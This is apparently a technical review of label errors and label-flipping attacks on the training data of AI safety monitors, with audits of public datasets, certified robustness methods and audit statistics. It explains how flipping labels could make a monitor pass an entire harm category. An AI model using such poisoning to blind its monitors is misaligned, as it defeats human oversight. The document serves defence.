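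Both of these error rates are below one half. If the errors were random within each class, they would be ordinary class-conditional noise. A monitor that learned the probability of a noisy "unsafe" label and kept a threshold of 0.5 would then flag a comment only if its true probability of being toxic was above 67%. The developer could correct this by lowering the threshold to 0.42. But Simon's strategy of trusting every "unsafe" label would fail badly on such data.

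The ATBench rates are much lower, partly because rules and language models had filtered the records before the reviewers saw them. The reviewers corrected the detailed labels more often, such as the source of the risk or the type of failure, and changed at least one of these on 129 of the 497 unsafe records. A dataset can therefore have almost perfect safe/unsafe labels and still be unreliable for measuring errors by category.

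Correcting labels can also cause one-class flipping. *Protect* (2025) reports that the makers of a commercial guardrail relabelled their training data with a larger "teacher" model, which changed about 21% of the original safety labels, mostly from unsafe to safe. If the teacher was right, the original errors were mostly false alarms and relabelling fixed them. Wherever it was too lenient, relabelling turned correct "unsafe" labels into wrong "safe" ones.

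### Errors depend on content

Among the borderline WildGuardMix prompts, the students judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones and 7.0% of the others harmful despite an original label of "safe". Ferrao and colleagues suggest that adversarial framing, such as a fictional story around a request, hides harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. These errors are especially concerning because people who try to get past a monitor use the same framing.

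Moderation on the social network Bluesky has a similar weakness. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the authors judged posts by hand and found 2.7% of random posts unsafe, compared with 34.6% of a group of "near-moderated" posts, none of which had a label from Bluesky's moderation system. A monitor trained on Bluesky's decisions would learn from many unsafe posts labelled safe, concentrated in groups like the near-moderated posts.

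Agreement also varies with the type of text. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings, individual people agreed with a language model's labels on 88.1% of simple queries, 82.8% of queries rewritten as attacks and 72.6% of chatbot answers. For *IndicSafe* (2026), people checked 5% of GPT-4o's judgments on prompts about South Asia. Their agreement with the model ranged from κ = 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts, with hate speech (0.66) and political manipulation (0.61) in between.

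Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and language models the same long written definitions and had them label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour. The table shows how often three labellers failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm:

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
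|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

Part of the difference between categories may come from how common each one is in HarmBench, which has no separate hate-speech category. Labellers can easily agree that a conversation about something else is not hate speech. Non-violent crime is also a much broader category than hate speech, ranging from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing.

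These results rule out a single flip rate for all content. Decatur's model, with a separate rate for each region, fits them better. But Haiku's average miss rate of 35% doesn't show that every region's rate is below the model's limit of one half. The average would be the same if Haiku missed 60% of the toxic comments in a region containing one-fifth of them, and about 29% of the rest.

### Errors repeat across examples and labellers

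Developers often collect several labels for each example and take a majority vote. If three labellers each miss 10% of unsafe examples independently, the majority misses 2.8%. If they all miss the same 10%, the majority also misses 10%, and adding labellers who miss those same examples doesn't reduce the error.

Real labellers fall somewhere between these extremes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, disagreed on 10–20% of the answers, so at least some of their errors were different. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), two of the three pairs of automated judges agreed only moderately (κ of 0.47 and 0.48), and each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

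Berlin and Swanda warn that models from one family share biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that a definition is clear. For this reason, they used models from different companies. Berlin and Swanda also found two recurring human errors in the 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed. Annotators flagged words that merely sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. They also filed a conversation under one category and left it out of others that applied, for example choosing "financial harm" instead of "non-violent crime". In training data for a monitor of non-violent crime, the second error would mislabel a whole kind of unsafe example as safe.

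*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes relabelling samples from nine safety datasets with three models. The 20,133 samples on which all three models agreed about both the label and the category kept that label, and people reviewed the disputed ones. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it makes errors shared by all three models especially hard to catch, because no person reviews those samples.

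### Mistakes and disagreements about policy

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. Only the first is a plain mistake, so some apparent errors have no correct answer to compare with.

Oesterling and colleagues found examples of all three in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Annotators were told to judge only the chatbot's answers, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. That mistake labels safe examples as unsafe, the opposite of one-class flipping. Other annotators objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Experts labelled this safe, but the policy didn't settle the question. They also found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall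 majority called safe, and a majority vote removes those judgments from the training data.

Aegis 2.0, another public dataset for training safety classifiers, shows how much a policy choice can affect labels. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports that, of the 29,048 examples people annotated, the majority label was "unsafe" for 15,012, "safe" for 10,196 and "needs caution" for 3,840. Its permissive models were trained with "needs caution" counted as safe, whereas a developer with a strict policy would count those examples as unsafe, making 18,852 unsafe examples in total. By the strict standard, the permissive labels have a ρ of 20% and a τ of 13%, although nobody made a mistake. The differences all run in one direction and all involve borderline cases. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) used the label "unsafe" when annotators were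 evenly split on a prompt from the same dataset.

The choice of definition can affect labels even more than the treatment of close votes. When Berlin and Swanda had one language model label the HarmBench conversations under different definitions of non-violent crime, the labels differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven safety benchmarks but, because definitions vary, keeps each one's own definition of unsafe content.

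The theorems assume that each example has a true label, or at least a fixed probability p(x) of being unsafe. These depend on the labelling policy, so the noise rate ρ has no definite value until a developer has chosen a policy. A more detailed policy leaves fewer cases open. Berlin and Swanda reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on real chatbot conversations by replacing a one-paragraph policy with a long document of rulings on edge cases. However, the models can still agree on a wrong label if the document's ruling is wrong.

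### When a labeller has the same effect as an adversary

Oesterling and colleagues tested their method on two artificial annotators, both versions of GPT-4o. They told one, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe and the other, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe. Simple models of each annotator's labels revealed the difference.

The example of Alice also shows why the theorems don't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose that weapons is the hazard category with 2,000 unsafe examples in the earlier training set, which has 100,000 examples, half of them unsafe. An adversary could make error minimisation pass the whole category by relabelling 1,001 of the 2,000. If Alice labelled the set, all 2,000 would be marked safe, which makes τ 2% and ρ 4%. An adversary with 2,000 flips could produce identical data. A learner receives only the examples and their labels, so it would produce the same monitor in both cases.

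The random-noise guarantees fail here because the flip rate for weapons examples is 100%. Simon's strategy also fails, because no weapons example is still labelled unsafe. Only the results for adversaries who choose their flips still apply, and their guarantees are much weaker.

An accidental blind spot is easier for a developer to find than an attack. An adversary can choose the category that matters most and flip just enough labels to hide it, while a labeller's blind spots may fall on less important topics and aren't deliberately hidden. Labels from a person or an unrelated model would quickly expose Alice's treatment of weapons, but a test set that Alice had labelled would not.

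Researchers created Alice's blind spot on purpose, so it doesn't show how common such blind spots are. The audits show milder versions, such as the higher error rate on adversarial prompts, but they don't establish that any real harm category has lost most of its unsafe labels.

### Limits of the audits

Auditors who relabel a dataset also make mistakes, and these can badly distort the estimate of ρ, the share of unsafe examples labelled safe, when unsafe examples are rare. Suppose that a set of 10,000 examples is labelled correctly and 200 of them are unsafe. An auditor who recognises every unsafe example but wrongly calls 1% of the safe ones unsafe will report 98 unsafe examples labelled safe. The estimated ρ is then 98 out of 298, or 33%, when the true value is zero. Having a second auditor check just those 98 examples would remove most of the distortion.

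The measured error rate also depends on how the sample is chosen. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found wrong labels on 11.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, but on 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Ferrao and colleagues' borderline prompts probably have more errors than WildGuardMix as a whole for the same reason. For *TRACE* (2026), a chatbot safety benchmark, people relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen examples, and their agreement with the original labels was κ = 0.84. A random sample can represent the whole dataset, but kappa does not show how many of the errors are unsafe examples labelled safe and how many are the reverse.

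A random sample also contains few unsafe examples when they are rare in the dataset. If 2% of the dataset is unsafe, a sample of 1,000 includes about 20 unsafe examples. If 6 of these are mislabelled, the estimate of ρ is 30%, but the true value could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. The auditor could not be sure that ρ was below one half for the unsafe class as a whole, and would know almost nothing about individual categories.

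All these audits cover public datasets or data that researchers assembled for publication. Companies rarely publish error rates for the private data used to train their deployed monitors. They can afford more careful checking than most academic teams, but they rely heavily on language models to write and label examples, so one systematic model error could affect a very large number of labels.

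## Certificates and audits computed for a particular classifier

The theorems' bounds have to hold even for the worst distribution of inputs. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that for any learner there is a single distribution on which a targeted adversary can force an excess error of order √(dη) at arbitrarily large sample sizes. A developer with one monitor and one training set doesn't need to cover every distribution, and can use two kinds of calculation specific to that case.

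A certificate is a number computed for one of the monitor's decisions. If no more than that many training labels were flipped, the monitor would have made the same decision without the flips. An audit tests the trained monitor on a set of correctly labelled examples, without using the training data.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so flipping it can change only one vote.

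Suppose that 1,000 models vote on a request, with 900 voting "unsafe" and 100 voting "safe". Each flipped label changes at most one vote from "unsafe" to "safe". After 399 flips, the vote is still at least 501 to 499 for "unsafe". A 400th flip could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

The argument requires no assumptions about how the models learn, and it holds even if the adversary chooses the flips with full knowledge of the system. It covers flips in both directions, including one-class flipping. It also applies to flips made before the developer received the data. If someone had already flipped up to 399 labels by then, the original labels would have led to the same decision.

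The certificate holds only if the split does not depend on the labels. Otherwise, a flip could move an example from one part to another and change two votes. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples by input alone in their version for label flips. Training must also be deterministic, with a fixed order and random seeds, and no input may appear twice.

The main drawback is that each of the 1,000 models learns from only a thousandth of the labels. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The certified number is the number of label flips at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

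| Models | Flips certified | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 70.2% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 44.5% |

The vote loses little accuracy in the third column because all the models share features that a network learned from every image without labels. The last column shows the version that also protects against altered images, in which each model learned only from its own part of the training data. More models allow larger certificates, but *k* models can never certify more than *k*/2 flips.

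Monitors built from linear probes could share features in the same way, since the probes all read the protected model's activations. A thousand probes on 5,000 activations need about five million multiplications per token, far fewer than running a large language model requires. However, the flipped labels must not have influenced the activations, which could happen if the developer also trained the protected model on the dataset.

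The rarity of unsafe examples is a more serious problem. In the earlier training set of 10,000 examples, 200 are unsafe. If the set is divided equally among 1,000 models, each trains on ten examples, and at least 800 models train on no unsafe examples. Those models will presumably vote "safe" on everything. The monitor then passes every unsafe request by at least 800 votes to 200, and each of these wrong decisions has a certificate of at least 299 flips.

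A certificate protects wrong decisions as well as correct ones. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both classified correctly and certified, but measuring it requires a test set with correct labels.

With ten models instead of 1,000, each would see about 20 unsafe examples, but the certificate could cover at most five flips. It takes 31 flips to make error minimisation classify the 60-example topic as safe.

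This trade-off may be largely unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n examples to make a prediction reliably, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, voting among the most data-efficient learners available comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. Features that let each model learn from fewer examples could then help a developer more than a different way of combining the models would.

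### Voting with language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to an AI agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. This bound holds even if the adversary rewrites inputs as well as labels.

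500 models can certify at most 250, so the models must have agreed almost unanimously on at least half of the cases. Yet the agent chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A near-unanimous vote for the wrong tool would have produced an equally large certificate.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would remove the delay, but the developer would still have to pay for the computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

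The certificates for training on preference labels were much smaller, because they used only 20 models. With the language model Gemma2-2B and a simple vote, changing one training example could not alter the first token of the answer for 86% of prompts. With nine changed examples, this share fell to 10%, but a vote with a run-off between the two leading tokens raised it to 42%.

Voting can still help when an attack is too large for any certificate. Ghitu and Wicker also tried a known attack that manipulates 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 models. It succeeded in up to 49% of cases against single models and in less than 6% against the votes, though a different attack could succeed more often.

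*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which also concerns text models, bounds how far a given number of flipped labels can bias the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. This bound is less directly useful because it doesn't establish whether any particular answer would change.

### Averaging over random flips

Another kind of certificate relies on deliberately added label noise. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) consider training many classifiers, each on a fresh copy of the data in which every label is flipped with probability q. Their "smoothed" classifier gives the answer that most of these classifiers would give. An adversary's few flips make little difference among so many random ones, so they cannot overturn a large majority.

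If a share p of the classifiers agrees on an answer, the answer is safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

At q = 30%, a majority of 99% gives a certificate of 4 flips and a majority of 99.9999% gives 18. At q = 10%, the same majorities give 0 and 3. More noise gives a larger certificate for a given majority but makes large majorities harder to get. A tighter calculation by Rosenfeld and colleagues roughly doubles the number of certified flips.

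Confirming a majority of 99.9999% by experiment would take about three million training runs, all giving the same answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by fitting a linear classifier to fixed features by least squares. Its score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. The researchers can therefore calculate a limit on the chance that random label flips push the score across the threshold, without training extra classifiers.

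They tested the method on 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of test images, flipping at most 23 training labels could make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. The smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images against up to 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, it was certifiably correct on half of the images at 175 flips. Levine and Feizi's vote of 1,000 models achieved the same at more than twice as many flips.

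Text was harder, and the smoothed classifier was only about 79% accurate on 25,000 film reviews before any attack. Its features were simple averages over the words in each review, and most of those words had nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion. The activations of a modern language model would probably work much better as features, and a linear probe is already the kind of classifier the method needs.

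### Exact certificates

Voting and smoothing usually understate how many label flips a decision can withstand, while an exact certificate gives the true number. The calculation for voting assumes that one flip is enough to change any model's vote, although most models would probably need more.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, computed the first exact certificates of this kind for neural networks. Training an infinitely wide network in a certain way is equivalent to training a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity between inputs. They used this equivalence to turn the adversary's task, finding label flips that change a decision after retraining, into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so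 they used only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class.

They also distinguish certificates for single decisions from collective ones. A collective certificate assumes that the adversary must choose one set of flips for all test cases. In one experiment, they classified items in a network of scientific papers using 20 labelled examples. With four flips, an adversary could change any single decision of the graph-based classifiers they tested. But for each of the classifiers they compared in detail, no single set of four flips could change more than 60% of the decisions. The certificate for a single decision is relevant when an adversary wants a monitor to pass one particular request, and the collective certificate is relevant when the adversary needs it to pass many different ones.

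*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster method for support vector machines with a strong enough penalty on large weights. Under such a penalty, every training example counts equally. The score of a request is its total similarity to the examples labelled unsafe minus its total similarity to those labelled safe, and the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to that score.

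For example, suppose a flagged request has a score of 31 and the most similar unsafe examples contribute 1 each. Flipping one of these labels removes 1 from the unsafe total and adds 1 to the safe total, so the score falls by 2. After 15 flips the score is 1 and the monitor still flags the request, but after 16 it is −1, so the exact certificate is 15 flips. If all similarities are positive, flipping labels from unsafe to safe can only lower scores, so it cannot cause new false positives.

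On CIFAR-10, this method still certified some correct decisions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's certificates ended at 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined exact certificates with voting. If each of the 1,000 models in the earlier example needed at least five flips to change its vote, a tie would take at least 2,000 flips instead of 400.

With this extra information, a vote may not need many models. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median number of flips certified was 219 with ten models and 173 with 1,000. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the votes. For a monitor, using one model or only a few could avoid having models trained on no unsafe examples.

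For neural networks, these certificates are exact only at infinite width, so they give no exact guarantee for a fine-tuned language model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) covers networks of ordinary size by calculating a range for each weight that includes every value an adversary could cause. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these ranges can become too wide to be useful after a few steps of training.

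Linear probes are more promising. The certificates for support vector machines work with any measure of similarity, so they are exact for a probe trained as a support vector machine on fixed activations. But with the strong penalty that makes the calculation fast, the probe's weights are the sum of the unsafe activations minus the sum of the safe ones. With balanced classes, this is the unhinged solution from the earlier section on training methods. That solution can classify badly even with clean labels.

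### Certified budgets and real label errors

The certificates above mostly cover changes to only a small share of the training data. At the median, Levine and Feizi's vote covered 0.8% of the labels on CIFAR-10, and Ghitu and Wicker's covered 0.5% of the examples. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm changed an average of 6% of the labels in the safety datasets it examined, so ordinary label errors could exceed the certified number before an adversary flipped anything. Flipping 1,001 labels in a category of 2,000 examples is enough to make a classifier trained by error minimisation miss the category, and a vote of 1,000 models could not certify a decision against that many flips.

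Certificates are more useful to a developer who trusts most of the labels but worries about limited tampering, for example by one contractor who supplied 200 of them. They can also show which decisions should be reviewed. Ghitu and Wicker suggest marking the parts of an agent's proposed action that have weak certificates so that the user can check them. A monitor could likewise send requests with a close vote to a human reviewer.

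### Testing on a clean audit set

An audit doesn't require a limit on the number of flipped training labels. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) treats each test case as the toss of a biased coin, with the classifier's true error rate as the chance of an error. For a monitor, the same calculation applied only to unsafe cases bounds the false-negative rate directly.

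If the monitor catches all of 59 independent unsafe cases, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its false-negative rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5% or more, the chance of catching all 59 would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the monitor must catch all of 299 cases, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the upper limit on the rate.

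If the monitor misses some cases, the developer needs more of them to reach the same conclusion:

| Misses in the audit | Unsafe cases needed for a limit of 5% | Unsafe cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A monitor with a true false-negative rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 cases in the smallest sample, so it would usually fail this test even though it meets the limit. A larger sample with a few allowed misses is fairer, but the developer should fix the sample size and the number of allowed misses in advance.

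Langford warns against the common practice of estimating a margin of error from the observed variation. If no misses are observed, there is no variation, so the estimated margin is zero, as if the monitor were certain never to miss anything.

The limit holds however the monitor was trained, regardless of whether the training labels were flipped at random or by an adversary, whether the network memorised them, or which loss the developer used. But the developer must choose the monitor and its threshold before seeing the audit cases. If a developer tries 20 versions that each miss 5% of unsafe cases, with 59 new cases each time, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes without a miss. Requiring 117 cases without a miss for each version reduces this chance to 5%.

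The false-positive rate needs its own audit, since a monitor that flags everything never misses an unsafe case. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 safe cases with no flags. Reviewers must confirm that these cases are safe, because hidden unsafe examples distort this measurement, just as they distort the choice of threshold.

An audit requires far fewer examples than the theorems do. The Angluin–Laird bound needed 97 million training examples to limit the false-negative rate to 5% when 2% of cases were unsafe and the noise rate was at most 20%. But to find 59 unsafe cases for an audit, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 random cases if 2% are unsafe, and about 590,000 if one in 10,000 is. Reviewing only the cases the monitor flags would take less work, but it would leave out the unsafe cases the monitor misses.

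### How an audit can mislead

An audit that pools all unsafe cases can miss a classifier's failure on an entire category. Passing all 2,000 examples in the category as safe raised the overall false-negative rate only to 4%, so an audit could correctly show that the rate is below 5%.

Each category therefore needs its own sample, which for 20 categories means at least 1,180 unsafe cases in total. If the monitor catches them all, the developer can be 95% confident that no category has a false-negative rate of 5% or more. Even a good monitor would probably miss a few of these cases, so a realistic audit would have to be larger.

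Whoever caused the training errors must also have no influence over the audit labels. If the audit set has the same errors, the monitor's misses will be counted as correct decisions. Developers should therefore use different labellers for the audit set and prevent anyone who can edit the training data from editing the audit set.

Langford stresses that the only unverifiable assumption is that the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as future ones. If 59 audit cases are paraphrases of six requests, they may provide little more information than six cases would. Six cases without a miss show only that the false-negative rate is below 39%.

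An audit also cannot cover a category nobody thought to include, or requests unlike those in the audit set. Flipped labels can make this worse by encouraging a model to rely on superficial cues. In Wu's reward models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the training pairs were swapped. A monitor that relied on a similar cue might catch every audit case that had the cue but miss real unsafe requests that lacked it. People trying to evade the monitor will also look for requests it misses, so developers need to add new cases and repeat the audit.

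The table compares certificates and audits with the theorems on random flips:

| | Certificate | Clean audit set | Theorem on random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes about the flips | No more than the certified number | Nothing, if they don't affect the audit labels | They are random, with rates below one half |
| What else it assumes | A training method designed for certification | Independent, correctly labelled cases like those in use, and a monitor fixed in advance | A perfect rule in the family, a suitable learner, and requests in use like the training data |
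| What it bounds | The number of flips that one decision can survive | The false-negative or false-positive rate on cases like those in the audit | Overall error, so the false-negative rate may be as high as ε/π |
| What it leaves open | Whether the decision is correct | Single decisions, and categories without their own sample | Single decisions and small categories |
| What it costs | Many models or a restricted type of model, and often some accuracy | At least 59 checked unsafe cases per category for a 5% limit, or 299 for 1% | Possibly millions of training examples |
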